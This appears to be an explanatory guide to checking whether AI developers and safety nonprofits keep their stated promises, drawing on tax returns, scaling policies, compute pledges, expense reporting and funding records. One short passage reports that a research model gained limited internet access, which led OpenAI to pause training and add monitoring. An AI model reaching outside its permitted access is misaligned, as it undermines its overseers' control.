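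Contracts and grant agreements can be as binding as a certificate, but usually only the parties can enforce them, and outsiders seldom see them. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) warns investors that the company's duty to OpenAI's mission takes precedence over "any obligation to generate a profit." The clause protects the company against investors who want more profit, but it gives the public no obvious way to complain if the company neglects the mission. A donor has more control over a grant agreement and can write into it both a promise and a right to get the money back.

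An organization can usually rewrite the policies on its website whenever it likes. Despite its name, OpenAI's 2018 Charter is a published statement of principles, separate from the company's certificate of incorporation, although contracts such as the Aestas agreement refer to it. An article in Tech Policy Press urged OpenAI to use the legal charter of its new public benefit corporation to explain what "safe" and "benefit all of humanity" mean, because commitments there would be "public and durable." Legislation can also make a policy more binding. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and to explain material changes.

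Speeches and interviews are the least binding sources, but they can show what leaders meant by a vague phrase elsewhere. They may also have persuaded people to give money or take a job. A reviewer should record them and, when two sources conflict, give more weight to the higher-ranking one.

### Dating and comparing versions

The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine keeps dated copies of web pages. A reviewer can find when an organization changed a promise by looking for the last copy with the old wording and the first with the new. The change happened between those two dates. The Wayback Machine can also mark the differences between two copies. The archive never saved some pages and has removed others at their owners' request, so a missing copy is weak evidence that a promise never existed. The reviewer should also save the current version, since the organization may change it later.

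ProPublica's *Openai Inc* page lists every OpenAI tax return from 2016 to 2024, with a warning that amended returns may be missing. Willison copied the mission statement from each return into software that programmers use to track edits, which showed every change as a deletion or insertion. A word processor's document-comparison feature shows changes the same way.

The returns are easy to misread. The front page of OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2022 has a space for the mission, but it contains only a reference to Schedule O, a supplement near the end. The year on a return also differs from the date of its wording. OpenAI signed its return for 2023 on November 13, 2024, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed the return for 2024 on November 17, 2025. The new mission statement in the 2024 return therefore shows how OpenAI described itself in late 2025, after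 its restructuring.

A reviewer can also use one document to help date another. The bylaws on file in California allow at most seven directors. Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, which republishes the return for 2018, lists eight voting board members and reports no significant change to the governing documents, so OpenAI had probably amended the bylaws before it filed the previous return. The mismatch is a reason to ask for a newer copy, though it is not evidence of wrongdoing.

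### Turning a mission into checkable statements

Once the record has dates, a reviewer can break a vague mission into statements that an organization's conduct could contradict. Four questions help:

- Who is supposed to benefit?
- By what means?
- What will the organization not do?
- What will it give up when its aims conflict?

OpenAI's documents answer some of these questions much better than others. Almost nothing the company did could clearly contradict a promise to benefit "all of humanity," since any useful product benefits someone. Its older promise to distribute AI's benefits "as widely and evenly" as possible at least gives a direction, so a reviewer could object to a decision that concentrated them. As for means, OpenAI stated in the Charter that it would try to build safe and beneficial AGI itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if it helped others do so. The 2015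 certificate flatly prohibits any part of the nonprofit's net income or assets from benefiting a director, officer or other private person.

Organizations seldom answer the fourth question, but their answers are often the most useful, because a promise is easier to test when it states what the organization would give up. In the Charter, as summarized by AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, OpenAI pledged to assist another safety-conscious project that was close to completing AGI "rather than compete." The Charter's example of when this would apply is a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI would still decide whether the rival was safety-conscious and how close it was, so a reviewer should record who makes those judgments along with the promise.

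A reviewer might restate the Tarn Institute's promise to publish its findings as "Tarn publishes the results of every risk study it completes, including results that embarrass a client." The charter does not mention clients, so the record should label the phrase about them as the reviewer's interpretation. The reviewer can then send the list to Tarn and ask for corrections. If Tarn replies that its contract tests don't count as findings, both sides know what they disagree about before anyone has made an accusation.

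Some of the easiest promises to check are in obscure documents, such as tax returns. OpenAI reported in its 2020 return that it had no written whistleblower policy. In the supplement to its 2022 return, it stated that it would adopt one as part of a wider governance update. It gave no deadline, but the form includes a question about the policy every year, so a reader can check later returns to see when OpenAI first reports having one.

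### OpenAI's mission in its tax returns

In early 2026, Fortune (2026) correctly reported that OpenAI had removed all safety language, including the word "safely," from the mission statement in its latest return. But the article was wrong that "safely" had been in every previous filing. The word appeared in only two of the nine returns, those for 2022 and 2023.

The wording is easy to check in the original returns and republished data. Siviq has the text from 2016 and 2018, and Intellispect, a similar website, has the text from 2021. The text for 2020 and from 2022 onward is in the original returns, including OpenAI's *Form 990* for 2023. Willison's comparison covers 2017 and 2019, when the wording did not change.

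| Returns for | Change in the mission statement | Safety wording | "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 and 2017 | The original aim is to "advance digital intelligence" to benefit "humanity as a whole." OpenAI also wants to "openly share our plans and capabilities." | Help the world build "safe AI technology" | Present |
| 2018 and 2019 | The sentence about sharing is gone. | Same | Present |
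| 2020 | "As a whole" is gone. | Same | Present |
| 2021 | The aim is now to "build general-purpose artificial intelligence." | OpenAI itself will develop and deploy "safe AI technology" | Present |
| 2022 and 2023 | "Safely" appears before "benefits humanity." | "Safely," as well as "safe AI technology" | Present |
| 2024 | One sentence remains: to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity." | None | Absent |

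Fortune's mistake matters because it makes the change look like the end of a founding promise, although OpenAI used "safely" for only two years. However, all eight earlier returns included the phrase "safe AI technology", so a reporter could accurately have written that every previous mission statement mentioned safety in some form.

There is a good case that OpenAI only shortened its statement. The one-sentence version is older than the version with "safely." OpenAI used it in the Charter in 2018 and again when announcing the for-profit partnership (OpenAI, 2019). OpenAI (2025) quoted it to California's attorney general in May 2025, six months before signing the return that made the news. The critics behind the open letter quoted nearly the same words from the articles, which have more authority than a tax return. The return for 2024 still refers to AI that "safely benefits humanity" in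 its description of the year's work. That work included a new safety committee and research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend.

OpenAI used to accompany the short sentence with language about safety, though. In the Charter, OpenAI followed it with the commitment to "safe and beneficial AGI," and in the 2019 announcement the sentence continued, "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI." The mission statement for 2024 contains only the short sentence.

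Fortune reported concern that OpenAI would give safety less attention now that investors expected profits. Willison joked that OpenAI could finally focus on financial returns. The best evidence for this reading is that OpenAI dropped the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" from the first tax return it signed after its restructuring. The phrase had survived every edit since 2016, but its deletion attracted less attention than the deletion of "safely."

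A similar change further down the form makes brevity a less complete explanation. In the return for 2022, OpenAI stated that its related companies were legally bound to pursue the mission, "such as following uncompromised principles of safety and broad benefit," and were "unencumbered by profit incentives." The return for 2024 still states that they are legally bound but omits both phrases, although the description there runs to hundreds of words.

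Removing "safely" is therefore weak evidence of changed priorities, and removing the wording about profit is stronger evidence. Even the second change may be innocent, since deleting the phrase made the tax return more accurate if it no longer described a group of companies with ordinary investors. The deletion would still mean that OpenAI's stated goals had changed, and that donors who had relied on the phrase were owed an explanation, which a tax form does not provide.

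### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic changed a more specific promise. In September 2023, it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted AI models into levels by how dangerous their abilities could be and set protective measures for each level. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models advanced faster than those measures. This promise did not depend on competitors doing the same.

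Anthropic's promise always had exceptions. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building dangerous AI. A revision in October 2024 added that Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Anyone who saved only the 2023 text would miss this second exception and overstate what Anthropic gave up in 2026.

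The third version, in February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do. It dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. *Time* magazine reported that Anthropic would delay development if its leaders believed both that the company was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic also promised to publish regular reports on the risks from its models and a roadmap of safety goals, which it described as targets rather than firm commitments.

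Anthropic gave three reasons besides its argument that a developer that holds back alone loses ground to less responsible ones. Tests had proved too imprecise to show clearly when a model had crossed a danger threshold. Governments had acted more slowly than the company had hoped, and one company probably could not achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone.

Problems with the tests are a good reason to redesign the thresholds, but they do not explain why uncertainty should favor continuing. Anthropic made its promise in 2023 even though the argument about competitors already applied, but it could reply that it had expected its example and new laws to lead other companies to do the same. The new condition also leaves much more to its leaders' judgment. A company in second place would never meet it, and one in first place would have to admit both that it was ahead and that its work was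 dangerous. The promised risk reports are easier to check because readers can see whether they appear on time and what they contain.

On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." "Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO" (The Next Web, November 2026) reported the charge that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the February decision. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week ("AISN #86," Center for AI Safety, November 2026).

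The dated texts support the organizers' point about the pause commitment, subject to the exceptions already in the 2024 version. They cannot show whether Anthropic is racing, which depends on what it builds and when. Whether it is "safe" depends on the standard, and many signers may have had different standards in mind, since they ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. The number of signatures is therefore better evidence of how widely people distrust the company than of any particular broken promise.

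Anthropic announced the change and published its reasons, as an organization making an honest revision would. That does not make the new policy good, and it does little to help employees who joined because of the old one.

### The Singularity Institute's change of aim

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence made a larger change to its aim than either company made to its wording. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded it in 2000 with the entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins to build an AI that could improve itself. Yudkowsky wanted this to happen as soon as possible, and thought that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and do it.

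Over the next few years, Yudkowsky came to believe that such a machine could pursue almost any goal, and would probably kill everyone unless its designers first learned how to give it the right goals. The institute made that problem its main subject. In 2008, Yudkowsky published a series of essays on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in which he described the original plan, called it a serious mistake and explained the change. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in 2013.

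For years after it began to stress the danger, MIRI still hoped to help build a safe superintelligence. In January 2024, it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it thought the research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It now calls for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI.

A donor can follow this history because the leaders published the old aim, the new aim and their reasons. They also risked less by being open than OpenAI or Anthropic would, since the institute was small and had no investors or paying customers to lose. The fullest account of the first change came several years after Yudkowsky's views had shifted, too late to help someone deciding whether to give in 2002. The 2024 announcement was more useful, because donors who had been funding mathematical research learned from it that this work was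 no longer the priority and could give elsewhere.

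## Comparing promises with spending, staffing and decisions

Once the promises are on record, a reviewer can compare them with what the organization does. Spending is usually the easiest to observe, but the same accounts can be consistent with opposite aims. Outsiders see less of an organization's hiring, pay, use of computing power and decisions that involve a sacrifice, but these help to show which aims it is pursuing.

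### When the share falls and the amount rises

Suppose the fictional Ketter Institute promised in 2021 to devote most of its resources to AI safety research, and its yearly spending tripled over the next five years.

| | 2021 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $10 million | $30 million | +$20 million |
| Research | $7 million | $9 million | +$2 million |
| Everything else | $3 million | $21 million | +$18 million |
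| Research share | 70% | 30% | −40 points |

A critic could point out that research fell from over two-thirds of Ketter's spending to less than a third, and Ketter's director could reply that the institute spends more on research than ever. Both would be right, and the wording of the promise determines which figure matters. Ketter has broken a promise to devote "most of its resources" to research, but it would have kept a promise to "continue and expand" its research. A donor deciding whether to give now might care more about how Ketter spent its recent growth. Only $2 million of the additional $20 million went to research, so if Ketter spends new gifts the same way, ten cents of each dollar will go to research.

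Even the rise from $7 million to $9 million may not mean more research. If the average cost of employing and equipping a researcher rose from $200,000 to $300,000, Ketter could afford 35 researchers in 2021 but only 30 in 2026. A reviewer should therefore ask for headcounts as well as spending figures.

It also matters who decided how to spend the money. Suppose donors gave Ketter $18 million in 2026 that it could use only for training courses and policy work. Of the $12 million it could spend freely, it put $9 million, or 75 percent, into research. Its leaders would seem as committed to research as they were in 2021. Suppose instead that a foundation gave $9 million solely for research, and Ketter spent none of its other $21 million on it. The totals are the same, but in the second case Ketter does research only because the foundation requires it. Audited financial statements usually show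 how much restricted money a nonprofit spent, and the grant agreements show what the donors wanted.

Donors' restrictions do not entirely excuse the leaders, who chose which grants to seek. Ketter's grant applications, including the unsuccessful ones, would show whether it tried to raise money for research. Its internal budget requests would show whether the research director asked for more and was refused, and its budget from a year when money was short would show what it cut first. If the leaders now believe that policy work reduces risk more than research does, the shift could be an honest change of goals, provided they announced it.

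The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported an exchange about the nonprofit's money at the May 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. OpenAI's lawyer put the nonprofit's stake in the company at about $200 billion and asked David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert whom Musk's lawyers were paying $1,500 an hour, whether the nonprofit lacked the money for any part of its mission. Schizer answered that OpenAI could have had more money if its board had done its job. Neither point settles what the nonprofit's operative goals are, because a valuable stake shows only what it could afford to do.

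### What the expense categories hide

On Form 990, a nonprofit must divide its expenses, including pay, among programs, administration and fundraising. Donors often look at the share that goes to programs, but research, public education and policy work can all count as programs. If Ketter spent 10 percent on administration and fundraising in both years, its program share would stay at 90 percent, and a donor who checked only that figure would miss the change. The nonprofit also reports the cost of its largest programs, which is more useful, though it decides how to group its work into programs.

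Nonprofits do not always divide their expenses honestly. In an interview with Poets&Quants (2024), the accounting researcher Michelle Yetman recalled an official report that half of nonprofits claimed to have spent nothing on fundraising. Krishnan, Yetman and Yetman (2006) investigated these zeros in *Expense misreporting in nonprofit organizations* and concluded that at least some came from improper reporting. Misreporting was more common where managers had more to gain from it. The researchers inferred what managers had to gain from earlier findings that linked reported expenses to managers' pay and to donations. Misreporting was less common among nonprofits that used an outside accountant, and it became less likely after a change in the accounting rules for activities that combine fundraising with other purposes.

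A zero can also be legitimate, for example if a parent organization raises all the money. *Financially supported nonprofits and IRS Form 990 expense reporting* (Allen, Corradino and McAllister, 2024) examines this explanation and notes its implications for researchers who treat a zero as an error or a sign of poor reporting. Related organizations can make a single return misleading even when every number in it is correct. *Functional Expense Reporting for Nonprofits* (2006) describes case studies in which most of the larger nonprofits were groups of linked entities. In three of the five largest cases, one entity's return contained all or almost all of the group's administrative and fundraising costs, so the other entities appeared to have little or no overhead. A reviewer of an AI safety charity with an affiliated lobbying group should therefore read both returns together.

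This research concerns overhead at ordinary charities, and much of it is about twenty years old. It doesn't show how often nonprofits report spending on one program as spending on another, which is the more important question at Ketter. But an organization whose donors prefer research has a similar incentive, and it often has to estimate how staff divide their time. Suppose some Ketter staff write both research papers and policy briefs, and Ketter counts their $3 million in pay as policy spending. If it counted that pay as research instead, it could report $12 million for research, or 40 percent of its spending, without inventing any expenses. A reviewer can ask how Ketter makes these estimates and whether its method changed between 2021 and 2026, then compare the answers with what the staff produced.

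### Hires, departures and promotions

Changes in who holds authority can show a shift in priorities before the financial accounts do. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified at the Musk trial about the directors who joined after the board fired and rehired Sam Altman in November 2023. She had worried that they lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the directors they replaced. She also said the company became less focused on research and more focused on products. Her testimony helped Musk, who runs a competing AI company and whose lawyers chose her as a witness. Anyone can check the directors' backgrounds, but her impression of the company's focus is harder to test.

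Departures attract more attention than appointments. In August 2024, Fortune (2024) named eight people who had left OpenAI, including the cofounder John Schulman, after the leaders of its best-known safety team resigned in May. One of those leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Another safety researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership." These statements are better evidence of a gap between stated and operative goals than a list of names, because people also leave for higher pay, a new company or a rest.

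A reviewer can learn more from a list of people who left by comparing it with normal turnover. If 15 percent of a company's staff leave each year, a safety team of thirty should lose four or five people. If it loses twelve, something probably made that team a worse place to work. The cause could still be a bad manager or a competitor offering better pay, so the reviewer should contact several of the people who left, including some who haven't spoken publicly.

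Former employees' silence is poor evidence that they left satisfied if they believe the company might take back their equity for criticizing it. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to do this. Altman replied that he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was changing its paperwork.

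Pay and promotion show which work an organization rewards. Form 990 lists the pay of officers and some of the highest-paid employees, so an outsider can see whether a nonprofit's head of research earns as much as its head of fundraising. Market rates can explain a difference in pay, so a gap that widens over several years is better evidence than a single year's figures. Insiders can look at who gets promoted, and especially at what happened to the last few people who found a problem that delayed a project.

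*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports interviews with 17 people in China involved in red teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to make an AI system misbehave to find its faults. More than half had less than a year's experience, and some worked for outside contractors. The study found that organizational resistance and inertia made the work less effective and that some red teamers were marginalized. It also cites earlier research in which technology workers treated AI ethics duties as low-status "chores." Inexperience is normal in a new occupation. Because the researchers found participants through social networks and referrals, the results do not show how common these conditions are. They do suggest that when a company advertises its red team, it is useful to ask whether anyone on the team has the standing to delay a product.

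### Computing power and the Superalignment pledge

Computing power is often scarcer than money at an AI company, so how managers allocate chips reveals their priorities. Companies rarely publish these figures. OpenAI's Superalignment team is unusual because the company made a public promise and several insiders later described what the team received.

OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, under Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Its task was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI believed this problem could affect the risk of human extinction, and in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) it promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far to the work over four years.

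The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that came to 100 units, the promise was worth 20. If OpenAI used 100 units in the first year and doubled its use every year, it would use 1,500 over the four years, and 20 would be about 1.3 percent of that. These numbers are invented, but the share would shrink in the same way at any fast-growing company. The announcement was also unclear about who would receive the computing power. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute.

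In May 2024, half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it had never received anything close to the promised amount. OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for chips, including requests for extra capacity between quarterly budgets. The team published experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source told Kahn that a lack of computing power had held back its more ambitious ideas. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute."

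By then the team no longer existed. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement. In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike announced their departures within days of each other, and OpenAI told the remaining 25 or so members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported that the team's work would become part of the company's wider research. The Mendocino Voice's account of Campbell's testimony puts the team's end in late 2024, when OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team, but the May reports are more reliable on the date because they were written at the time.

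OpenAI could point out in its defense that less than one of the four years had passed. One of Kahn's sources also said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent, so OpenAI might have meant 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. It might also have counted alignment work by other teams. But Kahn's article includes no figures from OpenAI on either point, and the company did not respond to his request for comment. A plan to deliver most of the computing power in the fourth year is also hard to reconcile with disbanding the team in the first.

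OpenAI may have disbanded the team without deciding to do less safety work. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took seriously the possibility that researchers would do better inside the wider research group than in an isolated team, but granted that critics had good reason for doubt. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach that relied more on rigorous testing of models under development. That is a real strategy, but it replaces much of the research that the pledge was supposed to fund, because the team was meant to prepare for systems that nobody had built yet.

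There is strong evidence that OpenAI did not give the team computing power at anything near the steady rate needed to reach the promised total. Kahn's sources were anonymous, mostly because they feared losing their jobs or equity, but there were several, and Leike's public statement fits their account. The evidence about OpenAI's total spending on alignment is much weaker. The sources also disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said the shortage worsened after the fight over Altman, when the team lost Sutskever's influence, while another said the team had been short of computing power from the start. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still publish an account of what it spent.

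To make a promise like this checkable, a donor or board member should ask for the quantity, the yearly schedule, the team that will receive it and the person who will report on delivery. OpenAI's announcement gave a percentage but did not specify the other details.

### Choices that cost something

A decision is most informative about an organization's goals when its stated goal conflicts with its interests. For example, if an institute promises to publish its findings, publishing a study that may lose it the next grant is stronger evidence of that commitment than publishing one that flatters its funder.

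A sacrifice is stronger evidence of an organization's commitment when a less committed organization would be unlikely to make it. Suppose a company that puts safety first would delay a product after a worrying test 60 percent of the time, and a company that puts revenue first would do so 10 percent of the time. A delay is then six times as likely from the first company. But if a newspaper has already reported the test, the second company may delay half the time to protect its reputation, and a delay is then only 1.2 times as likely from the first. These probabilities are guesses, but they show why a sacrifice made in private can be better evidence than one made under pressure.

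In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI had paused some training of its most advanced models and introduced monitoring that used about a fifth more computing power. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company paused again from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited internet access. Pausing delays a company's work while its competitors continue, so these decisions are better evidence of its priorities than a new policy document would be.

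They are still mixed evidence. A company has selfish reasons to stop a model from reaching the internet without permission, such as fear of lawsuits and regulators. The 20 percent figure comes from OpenAI, and it resembles the 2023 pledge only in size, because monitoring protects against the models OpenAI has now, while the Superalignment team was supposed to learn how to control much more capable ones. Constantin also reported that Anthropic saw no need to pause, which would count against Anthropic only if it faced a comparable problem.

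A nonprofit's most revealing choices may not appear in its accounts. A tax return, for example, has no line for a contract that the organization turned down. Leaders are happy to describe the tempting offers they refused but less likely to mention the ones they accepted, so a reviewer should not let them choose the examples. It is better to list the occasions when a promise was likely to be inconvenient, such as a contract renewal or the completion of a critical report, and then ask what happened on each. Some organizations have never faced such an occasion, so even a spotless record gives little indication of what they would do if they did.

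### Scoring companies against their commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* assesses 16 companies against the eight commitments that AI companies made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outside experts test its models. For each company, two researchers independently answered every question using what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of 480 answers, and the whole group settled the rest.

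OpenAI scored highest, satisfying 25 of the 30 questions (83.3 percent). Anthropic scored 80 percent and Google 76.7 percent, while the average was 53 percent. Apple scored lowest, at 13.3 percent, but it had signed only in July 2024 and had less than six months to publish anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, had the six highest scores. They may have kept more of their promises or had more staff to document what they did.

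Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The paper's stated average for this commitment is 17 percent, but its detailed results average 22.9 percent. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which has a score of zero in the first calculation and 100 percent in the second. The second-lowest average was 34.4 percent, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, with eight companies scoring zero. The highest average was 92.2 percent, for labeling AI-generated sound and images, but companies that made no such products received credit automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 83.9 percent.

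The researchers excluded journalism and leaks, which made the comparison fairer but prevented them from catching a company that published one thing and did another. Kahn's reporting on the Superalignment team, for example, could not have affected OpenAI's score. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company also did something that undermined it. Meta's partnerships with child-safety groups earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. A company can therefore score high by documenting relevant activity, even if its other actions outweighed that activity.

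*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI, scores the documents in which 12 companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. It uses 65 weighted criteria adapted partly from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied the best practice found anywhere in the group would have scored 54 percent, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low scores.

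The documents were particularly weak on who could stop a dangerous project. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audits, and most scored zero on having a senior executive responsible for risk. All scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk they would accept. These scores measure written commitments, and a company could behave better or worse than its document. The scores also predate Anthropic's February 2026 revision. Judging what companies actually do requires more access, such as the access the evaluator METR has had when reviewing Anthropic's risk reports.

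The latest broad comparison is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index for summer 2026, in which seven experts graded nine companies. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reported that Anthropic led in five of six areas but that the panel criticized its "questionable military engagements." Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reported that Anthropic ranked first but that the industry as a whole failed to address existential threats. Ranking first shows only that the other companies did worse. The institute also campaigns on AI risk, so the reasons for each grade matter as well as the order.

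The scores cannot be combined into one measure of honesty because they use different standards. OpenAI's 83.3 percent was measured against loosely worded promises that a company could often satisfy with some published activity, while Anthropic's 34 percent was measured against a demanding ideal that it had never promised to meet. The answers to individual questions are more useful than the totals for comparing stated and operative goals, because each answer can be compared with a particular promise.

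### What wording can reveal

The language of a promise can offer a clue to whether anyone is carrying it out. In *The Grammar of Decoupling*, Crilly, Hansen and Zollo (2016) analyzed the grammar of 261 interviews from a study of 12 multinational corporations and their stakeholders. Firms that carried out their sustainability policies covered the same subjects as firms that did not, but in more complex language.

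Firms that had not put their policies into practice tended to join aims with "and," as in a promise to do well for shareholders and for the planet, according to *Weasel words*, Crilly's article for general readers. Firms that had were more likely to use words such as "if," "not" and "never," which acknowledge conflicts and mark limits. One plausible reason is that people who have tried to carry out a policy have run into its difficulties and mention them. Crilly also treats heavy use of the future tense, an inclusive "we" and excessive certainty as warning signs.

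At Ketter, a sentence such as "We will advance research and policy and public understanding" would be a mild warning sign. "We pay for policy work only from grants given for it, and we do not cut research to cover a shortfall" would be more reassuring. It is also much easier to check, which matters more than its grammar.

Qualifications can also weaken a promise. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the safety frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including a pause in development. Unlike "we will not release the model if it fails this test," a promise that "we may consider a delay as appropriate" lets the company do anything. A crude count of qualifying words might make such a company look careful, so readers have to check whether each qualification narrows the company's options or preserves them.

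OpenAI's Superalignment announcement shows that wording can prove little in a single case. The announcement included a number and a deadline, and OpenAI admitted in it that the company was "not guaranteed to succeed." Few readers looking for Crilly's warning signs would have identified the computing pledge as the part most likely to fail. Crilly's study covered only 12 corporations and a different subject. A press office that has read it can also add a few qualifications to any statement.

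Crilly notes that firms using the suspicious style may simply have promised more than they can manage. The 2016 study found that specialists could detect the differences in language, while generalists and people with conflicts of interest missed them. A donor without technical knowledge might therefore ask an independent researcher to read an organization's safety policy and join a conversation with the staff who are supposed to carry it out. Those staff should be able to describe, without much preparation, the last time the policy hindered their work.

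## Tracing who pays

An organization may depart from its promises because a funder wanted something else. To check, a reviewer has to trace the organization's income to the people or companies that supplied it, who may be two or three steps removed from the name on the grant. Public records make this possible for much of the money in AI safety. It is harder to work out what the money changed, and people often mistake a traced donation for proof of influence.

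### Following a grant to its source

A grant usually leaves a record with both the giver and the recipient, so a reviewer can check one against the other.

1. Copy the organization's own list of donors and clients, and note its limits. Epoch AI's *Funders* page, published by a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, gives a date and amount for nearly every donation it lists. It leaves out donations under $70,000, may leave out contracts under $30,000, and gives no amounts for contracts.
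2. Search the databases that large grantmakers publish. They often describe what a grant was for, and may include grants that the recipient never announced.
3. Search other charities' Form 990 returns. A charity must name the American organizations to which it gave more than $5,000. For grants abroad, the public return gives the region but not the recipient, which is a serious gap in a field with many British groups.
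4. Read the returns of private foundations, which file a separate Form 990-PF. It names the foundation's main donors, the grants it paid and many of its investments.
5. For groups that spend money on elections, search the filings of the Federal Election Commission.
6. Whenever a record leads to an organization that passes on other people's money, repeat the steps for that organization.

The foundation returns are the most revealing. Good Ventures is the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *Form 990-PF* for the year to June 2023, it received $1.91 billion in contributions, all but $161,864 from Moskovitz. Its grants included $9.2 million to the Center for AI Safety and $17.9 million to Georgetown University for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank that works on AI policy. Because the think tank belongs to the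 university, its name appears only in the column for the grant's purpose, and someone who searched the list of recipients would miss it.

Returns also arrive late. Good Ventures dated this return May 2024, almost eleven months after the year ended, and the newest return summarized on ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* page covers the year to June 2024. The smallest groups barely appear in the records, because a nonprofit with income under $50,000 can file an electronic postcard with no accounts, and ProPublica's database excludes these postcards.

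### Intermediaries and dead ends

Donors commonly fund AI safety groups through three kinds of intermediary. A *fiscal sponsor* is an established charity that receives and manages money for a project that lacks its own tax exemption. Good Ventures' $1.2 million for 80,000 Hours, the career-advice organization, appears in the return as a grant to the Effective Ventures Foundation, which housed 80,000 Hours at the time. Such a grant is easy to trace if the donor states its purpose.

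A *regranter* collects money and chooses the recipients itself. In the same year, Good Ventures made four grants, totaling $5.87 million, to two Effective Ventures charities for a pair of funds that support effective altruism projects and work on the long-term future. The return does not show how the funds divided the money or who received it from them. A researcher funded by one of them might truthfully name the fund as the donor without mentioning Good Ventures.

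The third is a *donor-advised fund*, an account at a charity. The donor puts money in, takes the tax deduction immediately and recommends recipients later. The charity is legally the grantmaker. Its return lists the grants but does not connect them to particular accounts, so the public can't identify the donor unless the donor or the recipient discloses the name. Epoch AI does disclose names. It lists a $600,000 gift from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and $200,000 under Leopold Aschenbrenner, "awarded via Manifund." Manifund runs programs in which selected people direct other donors' money, so Aschenbrenner may have chosen the grant without paying for it.

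In politics, money most often becomes untraceable at a nonprofit that can keep its donors' names private. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit whose network includes one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans. Anthropic's gift is public, but another company could have given the same way without disclosing it. Combined totals can also hide how much of the money is traceable. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported that Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by technology workers, had raised $11.7 million between its super PAC, which has to name its donors, and its 501(c)(4), which does not.

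The reviewer should record any funding that can't be traced, though an untraced source is not evidence of wrongdoing. If 20 percent of a group's income has no known source, the table of funders should include a row for "unknown." Leaving it out would make every known donor look more important than the evidence supports.

### Support that is not money

A technical organization may depend less on cash than on computing credits, early access to a model or loaned staff. METR, for example, has taken no payment from AI companies for its evaluations but has used free access and credits from them. Form 990 does not count donated services or the free use of equipment as revenue. Audited financial statements may include them, and Form 990 has a schedule that reconciles the two totals, so a large difference is worth asking about.

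Suppose an evaluator receives $2 million in cash from foundations and computing credits with a list price of $3 million from an AI company. The company supplies 60 percent of the total, though none of the cash. But list prices can overstate what credits are worth. If the evaluator could buy equivalent computing elsewhere for $1 million, the company's share is only a third. Replacement cost is the better measure, but some support can't be replaced, such as early access to an unreleased model, which only its developer can offer.

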